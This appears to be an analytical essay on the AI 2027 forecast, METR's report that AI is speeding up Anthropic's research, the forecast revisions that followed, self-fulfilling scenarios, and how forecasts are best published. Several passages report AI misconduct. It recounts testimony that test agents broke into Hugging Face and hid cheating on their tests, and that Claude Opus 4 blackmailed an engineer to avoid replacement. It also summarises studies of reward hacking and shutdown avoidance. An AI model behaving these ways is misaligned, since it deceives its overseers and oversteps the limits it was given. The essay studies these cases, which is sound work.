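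Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thought the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is the process that drives an intelligence explosion.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the public can't see the evidence and has only one respected group's opinion of it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public,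 so it might have gained from looking fast. But it had also promised to take extra safety measures once AI sped up its research enough, which gave it a reason to want a lower estimate.

### From METR's figure to 2027

Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast (roughly, 80% of an extra 0.9 is 0.72). They concluded that Anthropic was five months ahead of AI 2027 on this measure, which was one of the worst in their February grading. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the February grading covered the industry and the November figure covers one company's overall progress.

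Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model had given a speedup this large by November 2026 less than a 4% chance. The team therefore tried several simpler methods:

- Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, gives an SAR in July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI can do gives late 2027.
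- Extending employees' reports of how much faster they work gives mid-2028.

They then kept only their model's simulated futures with a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026. Among those, the median date for an SAR is February 2027. The date is later if the futures must also have a speedup of 1.2 in May.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them depend on figures from Anthropic. Keeping only the futures that match the measured figure of 1.7 also ignores how unlikely that result seemed beforehand. METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace of 1.3. If AI caused 80% of the increase above 1, its contribution would be a speedup of 1.24, close to what others expected. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. When a forecaster thinks a result very unlikely and the measurement is this uncertain, the true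 figure is probably lower than the measured one.

The authors wrote that they wanted to publish quickly because of the urgency and that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusions. They also tried to work out why their model had been wrong but reached no firm answer. In a forum discussion of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, a reader had asked whether big swings in the forecast would come with plenty of warning or could happen suddenly. Lifland's median for an SAR had now moved from about 2030 to 2027 in under three months.

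### The responses of November 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this report, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She also thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

Zvi Mowshowitz thought the forecasters were right to move their dates earlier but worried that some people were "taking this too far too fast". He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and objected to treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He advised against any plan that needs time beyond 2027 or that fails if the crucial events come later.

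He was just as critical of people for waiting. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he pointed out that Anthropic had reported a speedup of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report. He had made only minor changes to his own view, because he had already made the major ones. His criticism is fair to anyone who ignored the earlier figure, but many people had good reason to doubt a company's claims about itself until an outside group had looked at the data.

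Karthik Tadepalli first published an explainer that largely accepted METR's findings, then changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the report concerns only AI research. People with long timelines often think that a superhuman AI researcher would still struggle to collect the data needed to master other fields, and the report offers no evidence on that question.

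His second argument is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in the compute used for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company will give them more chips. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the growth of experimental compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. This matters for the forecast because a company can't keep buying chips at an ever faster rate.

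He also calculated that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, as employees claimed, Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to giving up the latest AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their headcount to avoid going back to GPT-5.2. He estimated that this implies they work about 1.3 times as fast and that overall progress is only 10–12% faster. The full benefit of AI is larger, because OpenAI's question leaves out the help that GPT-5.2 already gave, but the median answer is still hard to reconcile with a factor of seven.

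Ramez Naam, a long-standing sceptic of an imminent takeoff, uses a different measure in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, based on data from inside OpenAI and Google about how often AI completes real tasks. He finds that AI can do tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% reliability, after his own adjustment. He calculates that the chart published with AI 2027 was more than 100 times too high, and that the gap is growing.

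Naam and METR could both be right. An AI that can reliably do only 16-minute tasks can still make research much faster if people break their work into small enough pieces, and METR heard that people mostly use AI as an assistant. But in AI 2027 the AIs soon do most of the research themselves, and Naam's figures show little sign of that.

### Did each side count only the news it liked?

Tadepalli calls people's reactions "suspiciously asymmetric" and mentions that some posted about feeling physically ill after reading METR's results. He thinks contrary evidence, such as Google DeepMind's sudden return to the front of the field, deserved more weight. If better internal models had given Anthropic and OpenAI a growing advantage, DeepMind should have struggled to catch up.

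A simple version of this charge doesn't fit the AI 2027 team. It published the later dates of December 2025 itself and graded its own story at 65%. The team opened its April update by reminding readers that it had promised to update in both directions. But of its two largest changes, the move to later dates came mainly from rethinking the model over several months, while the move to earlier dates came mainly from a single report that the team couldn't fully check. A report that Anthropic wasn't speeding up at all might not have pushed Lifland's median back three years within a week.

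Some sceptics were less even-handed. Sacks treated a few disappointing months as a refutation of predictions about later years, and headline writers in January treated a modest change in median forecasts as if the predicted catastrophe had been called off. Naam was more careful. He credited forecasters with some "stunningly accurate" predictions and reported METR's estimate, but he gave the estimate one paragraph and offered other explanations for the acceleration, including higher spending.

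Other people moved away from their own side's usual view. Rob Wiblin is a podcaster at 80,000 Hours, which has warned about AI risk for years. Twyman, in *Daily AI Report from D.C*, describes how Wiblin became doubtful about AI progress in early 2026, when timelines were getting longer. He publicly reversed himself about two months later, after programmers had started to praise the new coding agents.

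These cases suggest that people on both sides did some of this, but they can't show how common it was. A proper test would need commentators to state beforehand how much a particular result would change their views. Hardly anyone did, apart from the forecasters who had published probabilities.

By late November the remaining disagreement was smaller than the headlines implied. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel hosted a debate between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher whose median forecast for full automation is 2040. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs better than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's odds are about 1 to 4, so evidence four times as likely if the explosion is coming as if it isn't would raise Erdil's estimate to about 50%.

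## When a published scenario affects the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about people can change what it predicts. AI 2027 is mostly about decisions by companies and governments, and some of the people who make those decisions have probably read it. Publishing it could therefore make the events it describes more likely (a self-fulfilling forecast) or less likely (a self-defeating one).

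*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), by the sociologist Robert Merton, uses a bank run to show how a false prediction can come true because people believe it. A rumour spreads that a sound bank can't pay its depositors. They rush to withdraw their money, and because no bank keeps all its deposits in cash, it fails within days. Merton also noted the opposite case, which he called a suicidal prophecy, where people react to a prediction in a way that stops it from coming true.

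### Whether a public forecast can be right

Even when people react to a published forecast, a correct one often exists. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed this in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), as did Herbert Simon in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (1954). Simon considered voters who switch to the expected winner or rally to the expected loser. A pollster who knows how voters will react can publish a figure that already allows for the reaction.

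Suppose an AI disaster has a 30% chance of happening if nobody publishes a forecast. Suppose also that people respond to a published forecast by being more careful, which lowers that chance by 0.4 percentage points for every percentage point in the forecast. If the published probability is *a*, the actual probability is 0.3 − 0.4*a*.

In a simple example, a forecaster privately estimates a 0.3 probability of a bad outcome, but announcing a probability *a* worries people enough to lower the actual probability to 0.3 − 0.4*a*. If she announces 0.3, the probability falls to 0.18. If she announces 0.18 instead, people worry less, and the probability is about 0.23. Her announcement is accurate only if *a* = 0.3 − 0.4*a*, which gives *a* = 0.3 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.21.

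Suppose instead that people react by racing, so each percentage point in the published forecast raises the chance of disaster by 0.4 points. The equation becomes *a* = 0.3 + 0.4*a*, and the only correct announcement is 0.5. The chance of disaster before publication was 30% in both cases, but the correct public forecast is 21% if readers slow down and 50% if they race. A forecaster has to know how readers will react and roughly how strongly.

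The proofs also require the reaction to change gradually as the forecast changes. Suppose a government will cancel a project if the announced risk is above 20%, and cancelling cuts the risk from 30% to 5%. An announcement of 20% or less is then too low because the project continues, and a higher one is too high because the government cancels it, so no forecast can be correct. The outcome in AI 2027 depends on a yes-or-no decision of this type, about whether the committee keeps using Agent-4.

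The example also shows why a forecaster might exaggerate. Announcing 0.75 would reduce the disaster's probability to zero, as long as readers believed it. The AI 2027 team denies that it chose its predictions for their effect, but readers can't confirm this from the text.

Even an honest warning will look wrong if it works. If a forecaster announces 30% in a hundred cases like the first one, about 18 disasters will happen, and anyone who scores her forecasts will conclude that she overestimated the danger. A single case is even harder to judge. Programmers spent years repairing software before 1 January 2000, very little broke, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was never that great.

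If 2027 passes without an intelligence explosion, critics can call AI 2027 a false alarm and supporters can call it a successful warning. The outcome alone would not prove either side right. They would need evidence of what people did because of the scenario and whether those actions slowed AI down.

### The Citrini report

The best-known example of an AI scenario that may have affected events, in this case the stock market, is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which Citrini Research published on Sunday 22 February 2026. James van Geelen and Alap Shah wrote it as a financial memo from June 2028 that looks back on a crash.

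In their story, many companies make money because customers lack the time or patience to compare prices and fill in forms. AI agents do this work at almost no cost. Travel-booking sites lose business early, and financial advice, tax preparation and routine legal work follow. Well-paid staff lose their jobs, take casual work and push down wages there too. The economy still produces a lot, but the authors call much of this output "Ghost GDP", because it appears in the national accounts without becoming income that consumers spend.

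The trouble then spreads to finance. Software companies default on loans from private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system. Some firms that run these funds also own life insurers, which have invested savers' money in the same loans. The defaults lead to stricter capital requirements, which force asset sales when prices are already falling (The Online Citizen, *Citrini Research warns of 2028 economic collapse driven by artificial intelligence*, 2026). House prices drop in San Francisco, Seattle and Austin, and borrowers in rich neighbourhoods miss mortgage payments. By then unemployment is above 10%, and the S&P 500 has lost more than a third of its value.

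OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* quotes Van Geelen and Shah's opening line, "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction". They said they hoped to prepare readers for unlikely but severe outcomes.

On the Monday, every stock the report mentioned fell by several percent, according to Oninvest. IBM fell 13%, and Microsoft, Oracle, Visa and Mastercard also lost value. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". GMT8 Press' *The founder of Citrini expressed shock over its AI prediction* (2026) reports that Van Geelen said he would never have released the piece for free if he had known it could move the market.

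The scenario was only part of the reason shares fell. Marcellus, an investment firm, pointed out that investors had already spent several weeks selling shares in companies that AI might replace. Greenberg, who writes warnings about risky stocks, saw the reaction as a sign that the market was so fragile that almost any headline could have set it off. President Trump had also announced new global tariffs over the weekend. That Monday, Anthropic promoted its coding tool as a way to modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that many of IBM's customers still use, which gave investors a more direct reason to sell IBM than a story about 2028 did.

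To estimate the report's own effect, a researcher would compare the companies it named with similar companies it didn't name. All the named companies' shares fell, but van Geelen and Shah had chosen companies that already looked vulnerable to AI, and these would have fallen on any day when investors worried about AI. The investor Michael Burry, famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, also praised the report in public, and some people may have sold because of him. The report probably contributed to the falls in the shares it named, but the closing prices alone don't show by how much.

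Investors who sold may have understood that the scenario wasn't a prediction. Suppose a shareholder thinks a company would lose 80% of its value if the Citrini scenario happened, and reading the report raises his estimate of the chance of that from 5% to 10%. The shares are then worth about 4% less to him, even though he still considers the scenario unlikely. Labeling the scenario "not a prediction" doesn't and shouldn't remove this effect.

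In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the Citrini episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which is supposed to have sent thousands of Americans fleeing. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argued in *The Myth of the War of the Worlds Panic* (2013) that few people had heard the broadcast and that newspapers had greatly exaggerated the panic. Journalists like to report that a story caused chaos, so the Citrini headlines may be exaggerated too.

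Economists mostly objected to the report's logic. When a company sells something, the money becomes someone's income, so if workers earn less, owners earn more. Total spending falls only if the owners spend and invest less of the money than the workers would have. For example, if $100 billion a year moves from workers who spend 90% of their income to owners who spend 50%, consumer spending drops by $40 billion, and investment could make up some or all of that. AI would also make many things cheaper. The collapse described in the report is possible, but only if owners hoard a great deal of money and governments do little about it.

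Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal based on current economic data, including a rise in job advertisements for software engineers. Fortune (2026) described the rebuttal as a systematic debunking. The data are good evidence that mass layoffs hadn't begun by early 2026, but much weaker evidence about 2028, when the story's crisis takes place.

The report was also self-fulfilling only in a small way. It described falling share prices, and some share prices fell. Depositors' fear was enough to ruin Merton's bank, but the mass unemployment in the Citrini story depends on AI agents being able to do jobs such as an accountant's, and investors' fear doesn't give them that ability.

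### Investors and the race

AI 2027 could affect its own outcome more directly, because AI companies and their investors can act on it. In his mid-2025 interview with jasmi.news, Kokotajlo said he seriously worried about this and that it kept him up at night "a bit". He thought companies would put AI 2027 in their presentations to investors, raise more money and develop AI faster. He also thought they would cite it to excuse cutting corners on safety, by arguing that China or a less careful competitor would otherwise win.

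He gave two replies. First, he said the companies were looking for reasons to do what they already wanted. Without AI 2027 they would cite something else, so he doubted that it made much difference to their fundraising or behaviour. Second, he thought the benefits were worth the risk, because people have to know about a danger before they can avoid it. He said he would feel silly telling everyone that their bus was heading for a cliff but that they mustn't mention it in case the driver accelerated. He thought the best hope was to get the driver to brake.

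The bus argument is weaker if the driver has already decided to speed up, and Kokotajlo says in his other reply that the companies have. The two replies are still compatible, because a new essay should change the views of voters and politicians more than those of company leaders, as the experiments on newcomers suggest. Company leaders had thought about superintelligence for years and had money at stake, while most voters and politicians had barely considered it. But many investors are newcomers too, and the companies need their money.

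There is at least one claimed precedent. In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about AI, had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and helped DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, get funding when few people took AGI seriously. Altman was partly teasing a critic, so this isn't a careful estimate. Still, a warning that a technology could end the world plausibly also convinces some listeners that it will be powerful and worth owning.

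AI 2027 probably did less in this respect, because when it came out in April 2025, investors were already putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI and the companies had long been racing. Presentations to investors are usually private, so outsiders can't count how many cite the scenario, and even a complete count wouldn't show which investments depended on it.

### Access to policymakers

An author has access if policymakers read the work or invite the author to speak, and influence if the policymakers then do something they wouldn't otherwise have done. Access is easy to document. Examples include Vance's reported reading of AI 2027 and Kokotajlo's appearance before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026.

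The hearing was about attacks by AI agents. In July, during a cybersecurity test, agents made by OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports the testimony of Chris Painter, METR's president. He told the senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. He said about 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, roughly 700 took part in the break-in, and agents spent days trying to hide that they had cheated on their tests.

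In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) used the incident to describe what he expects next. He guessed there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. They would then have swarms hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face, and people would be like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs. This scenario is close to the plot of AI 2027, though his five-minute speech didn't mention it.

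He asked for far more transparency, complaining that METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents and had spent only six days on OpenAI's premises. He also asked companies to use less of their computing power for AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half for this, and suggested something like 10%, which would free the rest for customers and safety work.

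The senators' responses show little sign of influence so far. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, wants AI companies to pay for damage that their agents cause. But he had announced his bill the day before, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), so the testimony can't have prompted it. Joni Ernst, another Republican, said that China wouldn't pause if America did. Several senators supported Painter's call for more public reporting of incidents, which resembles Kokotajlo's first request. But the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, according to Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (2026).

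If Congress requires more reporting, it will be hard to attribute much of the change to AI 2027. Painter asked for it too, and lawmakers treated the break-in as proof that the danger was no longer hypothetical. The scenario may have helped by giving some senators a way to understand the incident. It may also have made Kokotajlo well known enough to invite, though his past at OpenAI might have gotten him invited anyway.

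On 5 October, Kokotajlo again called for transparency and slower development, this time before the New York City Council (dpa-AFX, *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing*, 2026). Gioino's *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (2026) quoted a warning from that hearing that safety fixes are "duct tape that will fall off later", a phrase Kokotajlo had used in the Senate. His wording was reaching the headlines, but this shows only that it was getting attention.

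A law limiting the share of computing power that companies can spend on AI research would be better evidence of a scenario's influence, because the idea is unusual and could be traced to the few people who had asked for it.

Kokotajlo also told the Senate how to recognise a real slowdown. Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had all agreed that companies should "pace the frontier", meaning limit how fast the most advanced AI improves. If companies did this, he said, progress towards automated research at OpenAI and Anthropic would visibly slow. This test would help with warnings that look wrong because people heeded them. If progress slowed just after a limit took effect, everyone could see why his 50% estimate for 2028 had turned out too high. METR's November report found that Anthropic had been speeding up, so the warnings had not visibly slowed that company, though it might have gone even faster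 without them.

### Stories in the training data

AI systems may also learn from scenarios. Developers first train a language model to predict huge amounts of text, mostly from the internet (pretraining), and then train it to behave as a helpful assistant (post-training). If the pretraining text is full of AIs that deceive people and seize power, a model that takes on the role of an AI might behave in the same way. Some readers therefore said that AI 2027 should not have been published.

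Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that he worries much less about how AI 2027 might affect models trained on it than about the race. He compared the problem to finding raccoons in the machinery of a moon rocket. Engineers should remove them, but nobody should board the rocket afterwards. Likewise, if the story could make a model seize power, a company should remove AI 2027 from its training data but still not trust the model.

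Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models can pick up a behaviour from text that describes it. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), they gave models extra pretraining on invented documents about Claude's supposed habit of reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating. The models then cheated more, although the documents contained no examples of how to do it. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies that such effects require the text to be very prominent in the training. It also points out that even simple post-training removed most of the reward hacking, as long as it addressed the model's behaviour and not just the format of its answers.

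Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*. They built four small language models that differed only in the text about AI they were trained on. The first was trained on ordinary internet text. For the second, they filtered out most text about AI, including stories about evil machines. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced important decisions and behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

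They then asked each model thousands of questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered the situations in only some of the questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| What the model read | Situations in the invented documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
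| Ordinary text without most AI content | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Training text about AI clearly affects a model's answers. But the extra stories of bad behaviour had a small effect, and none in situations they didn't cover. A model that picked at random would score 50%, so 51% doesn't show a tendency to misbehave. Stories of good behaviour had a far larger effect, which carried over to new situations and persisted after post-training. When the post-trained models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on these stories chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

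Surprisingly, after post-training, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs did better than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to train away. But adding such stories near the end of pretraining left some models worse after post-training, so the result doesn't show that the stories are safe. The models were also small, the team trained each version only once, and the tests had the models choose an answer, which is very different from acting as an agent.

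The amount of text matters too. If AI 2027 is 50,000 tokens long (tokens are the pieces of words that models read), the five billion tokens of invented documents in the main pretraining stage would equal 100,000 copies of it. AI 2027 has prompted many reviews and summaries, but its own effect on a model is probably tiny. The filtered model's lower scores suggest that everything written about AI, taken together, may matter more. But the filter removed ordinary discussion of AI as well as frightening stories, so the result doesn't show which removal lowered the scores.

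Anthropic has blamed frightening stories for a real model's behaviour. In tests set in an invented company, Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, and did so 96% of the time in one version, according to Silicon Canals. In May 2026, the company traced this to fiction on the internet, according to *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026). Anthropic's own wording was more cautious, saying "we believe" that the source was text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*.

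Anthropic's researchers also thought that gaps in their safety training had let the behaviour reappear when the model acted as an agent. According to Anthropic's account, they improved later models with documents about the principles Claude should follow and stories about AIs that behave admirably. The improvement is evidence that such stories help, but it doesn't prove that stories about badly behaved AIs caused the blackmail.

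Kokotajlo is right that a company shouldn't trust a model that a few stories could turn against it. But that is advice for companies, and he told the Senate that they are moving too fast and mistaking temporary fixes for solutions. If they deploy such a model anyway, a writer who adds to those stories has done some harm, though a single scenario probably does very little.

Safety researchers can also use a frightening scenario to train AIs against the behaviour it describes. Tice and colleagues took one of their test questions from the passage in AI 2027 where Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to itself. They then generated thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations, including some in which the AI gives its successor the goals its developers wanted.

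## Publishing choices that reduce misreading

Readers ignored the caveats on scenarios long before AI 2027. A 1972 book and a set of climate projections show how this happens, and they make some of the usual advice to AI forecasters look weaker.

### The Limits to Growth

In *The Limits to Growth* (1972), Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution to produce a dozen scenarios for the world up to 2100. In the first, which they called the "standard run", nobody changes course, and population and industry grow until resources run short and both collapse. In some of the others, people limit growth in time and live comfortably.

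*The Limits to Growth* (1972) said that its graphs weren't exact predictions for any particular year. It left the numbers off the vertical axes and kept the dates vague so that readers couldn't take precise values from them. Three economists reviewing it for the *New York Times* still called it "an empty and misleading work", and later critics said it had predicted that the world would run out of gold by 1981 and oil by 1992. Those dates come from a table in another chapter, which shows how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing exponentially. The next column assumes five times the reserves and gives oil 50 years instead of 20.

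The critics' misreading was partly understandable, because Meadows and colleagues did say with some confidence that growth would stop within a century if nothing changed, and "standard run" sounds like the name of the expected case. But the episode suggests that being vague about dates doesn't prevent misreading. Readers who want a date will take whichever one they can find, so authors are better off choosing it themselves.

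### RCP8.5

Climate scientists use shared projections of future greenhouse gases so they can compare their results. The set they adopted around 2011 had four projections, each named after the extra heating it would cause by 2100, in watts per square metre. The highest, RCP8.5, came from the upper end of published projections for a world without climate policy.

Many researchers and journalists then used RCP8.5 as "business as usual", meaning what would happen if governments did nothing new. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Emissions – the "Business as Usual" Story Is Misleading* (2020). They pointed out that RCP8.5 assumes a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, and asked researchers to label it an unlikely worst case. They also worried that overstating the danger could make people give up.

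Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway in *RCP8.5 Tracks Cumulative CO2 Emissions* (2020). They noted that total emissions since 2005 had been within 1% of it, and thought it was still the best match until mid-century. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on emissions from land use and that fossil-fuel emissions were heading lower. Both sides could be partly right, because a pathway that fits the first 15 years can still be a poor guide to the last 50.

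This required no misquotation. Researchers who wanted to compare action with inaction needed a pathway for inaction, and the highest one also gave the clearest results. The team that described RCP8.5 in 2011 had called it a relatively conservative business-as-usual case. When authors publish a set of scenarios without probabilities, users may therefore pick the most extreme one because it is the most useful to them, and an ambiguous label makes this easier. Safety advocates and sceptics both concentrated on AI 2027's race ending, the most extreme part of that scenario.

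### A title without a year

Many people see only a scenario's title, so the dispute over the name "AI 2027" is a reason to leave the year out of the next scenario's title. Omitting the year would somewhat reduce attention and accountability.

The team still put a year in its next title, the year superintelligence arrives if governments follow the team's advice. Someone who sees only the two titles could easily conclude that the forecasters had moved their date 13 years later, although the story's default date is 2030.

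The AI Futures Project paid Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, to criticise drafts of AI 2040. He recommended removing all the dates so that readers would focus on the details and not on 2040, according to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz's round-up of the responses. Mowshowitz thinks a story like this needs dates, and that critics would complain if there were none.

Zvi is right that a forecast needs dates, because nobody can check one without them. But AI 2040 is different, and its title shouldn't include a year that its own contributors treat so lightly. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the intelligence explosion follows soon after 2040 "just for narrative flow", and that people should wait until 2100 if the AIs say they need that long.

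The best compromise is probably to leave the date out of the title and keep dated claims in the text. This is a judgement, since nobody seems to have tested how changing a scenario's title affects what readers think its authors predicted.

### The odds before the story

A forecaster can also put the whole distribution at the top. AI 2027 could have done this in two sentences, saying that the story takes place in Kokotajlo's most likely year, that he gives even odds of AGI by 2028, and that his co-authors expect it later. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for Japanese executives written with help from AI, reports that the AI 2040 website now says the co-authors' medians were between 2031 and 2035 when AI 2027 was published, somewhat later than Alexander suggested on launch day. The two accounts may refer to different milestones, which readers shouldn't have to work out a year later.

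Authors may fear that admitting so much uncertainty will make them seem less credible, as one of the AI 2027 team did when Harms asked for more caveats. Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020). In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website, they added uncertainty to figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. A numerical range made people see the figure as less certain but only slightly reduced their trust in it and its source. Saying in words that the figure could be higher or lower reduced trust more.

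AI 2027's front page described the story as "one of many possible futures", which shows that the authors are unsure but not how unsure. On this evidence, a numerical estimate would have been better for both informing readers and earning their trust.

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), by David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por, describes another problem with expressing probabilities in words. The panel gives its phrases official meanings, so "very likely" means a probability above 90%. People who read sentences from its reports took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, and their readings varied with their politics and their views on climate change. Printing the numbers beside the words made the readings more accurate and more alike, whatever people's politics. *The Interpretation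 of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014), by Budescu and colleagues, reports similar results from 24 countries. Numbers in the sentence also worked better than a separate table of definitions.

Stating a number matters when readers are polarised, because a vague phrase lets each camp supply its own probability. The comparison with the separate table also counts against putting explanations in footnotes, as AI 2027 first did with its modal year.

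Publishing odds can also help preserve readers' trust when a forecast turns out to be wrong. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc asked people to decide whether to treat roads against ice. Those who saw the probability of freezing as well as the expected temperature made better decisions and lost less trust after a forecast was wrong. A reader who knew in April 2025 that AI 2027's authors put most of their probability on dates after 2027 would have less reason to feel deceived in 2028.

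This is the best-supported choice on the list, but the support is indirect because the experiments used single figures or sentences, and weather forecasters get feedback every day. A reader might see a distribution at the top and forget it after an hour with a gripping story. Authors could repeat the odds at the start of each chapter, for example by giving a 20% probability that the world reaches this point by that date, though this would spoil some of the suspense.

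### Several scenarios of equal prominence

Publishing several scenarios side by side keeps readers from mistaking one storyline for the forecast. Paul Schoemaker reported in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. This is some evidence for publishing several, although his students built scenarios rather than just reading them.

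CFG presents its five scenarios as cards on the same page, each introduced by a question. The question for "Plateau" is what happens if AI "runs out of steam, long before it runs out of scale". CFG lists each scenario's assumptions before the story starts. For Plateau, these include a shortage of good training data, agents that lose track of long tasks, slow adoption and nervous investors. Readers can see whether they disagree with any of them before the story can persuade them. Any author of a single scenario could include a similar list with almost no effort.

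However, RCP8.5 was also one of four scenarios, and people didn't use the four equally even though its sponsors gave them equal prominence and didn't rank the others below it. Planners also often warn that readers given three futures will treat the middle one as the forecast. When a set of scenarios comes without probabilities, readers have to judge for themselves which is most likely, and they usually know less than the author.

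A forecaster who thinks one path is more likely than the others hides that view by giving five paths equal space. Five good stories also take much more work than one, and none of the multi-scenario projects seems to have had an audience close to AI 2027's. *AI Scenarios 2030* opens with the warning that it is not a statement of policy, which suits a government that wants to test its plans without making headlines. An AI forecaster would do better to publish two or three futures with a probability for each, though this is mostly judgement.

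### Sceptics as reviewers or co-authors

A sceptic can spot a premise that everyone inside the project takes for granted. AI 2027 had sceptical reviewers, including Marcus, but didn't print their objections beside the relevant passages.

The team did better with AI 2040. It asked Ngo to write up his remaining criticisms for launch day and didn't review what he wrote. Hamamoto reports that the story also gives each author's estimate of the risk that misaligned AIs take over after a brief, company-led slowdown, from about 20% for Greenblatt to about 70% for Larsen and Kokotajlo. These separate estimates are more useful than an average of 50%, which would wrongly suggest that the authors agree.

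Working with sceptics probably won't bring the two sides to agreement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical, spend weeks looking for the sources of their dispute. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The two groups did understand each other better, and found that much of their dispute was about the longer term. The later joint essay by people from AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology had a similar result.

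Printing a signed dissent beside each disputed step is easier than full co-authorship. People with very different views might never finish a single story together, or might finish one that neither side believes. Nobody has tested whether signed dissents make hostile readers fairer, but they at least give those readers the best objection in a form they can quote accurately.

### Rules for grading and updates

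Philip Tetlock found in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that experts whose predictions failed often said they had been nearly right, or just early. Forecasters can make such excuses harder by saying in advance which claims they will grade, which sources they will use to check them and how they will combine the results. The AI 2027 team had to choose a method for averaging its grades after seeing the data. To its credit, it preferred methods that gave lower figures, but if it had published a rule in April 2025, readers would not have had to rely on its good faith.

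Grading rules can, however, lead authors to focus on whatever is easy to measure. A scenario could be right about revenue and test scores but wrong about whether AIs conceal their goals. Authors should therefore say which important claims they don't know how to grade.

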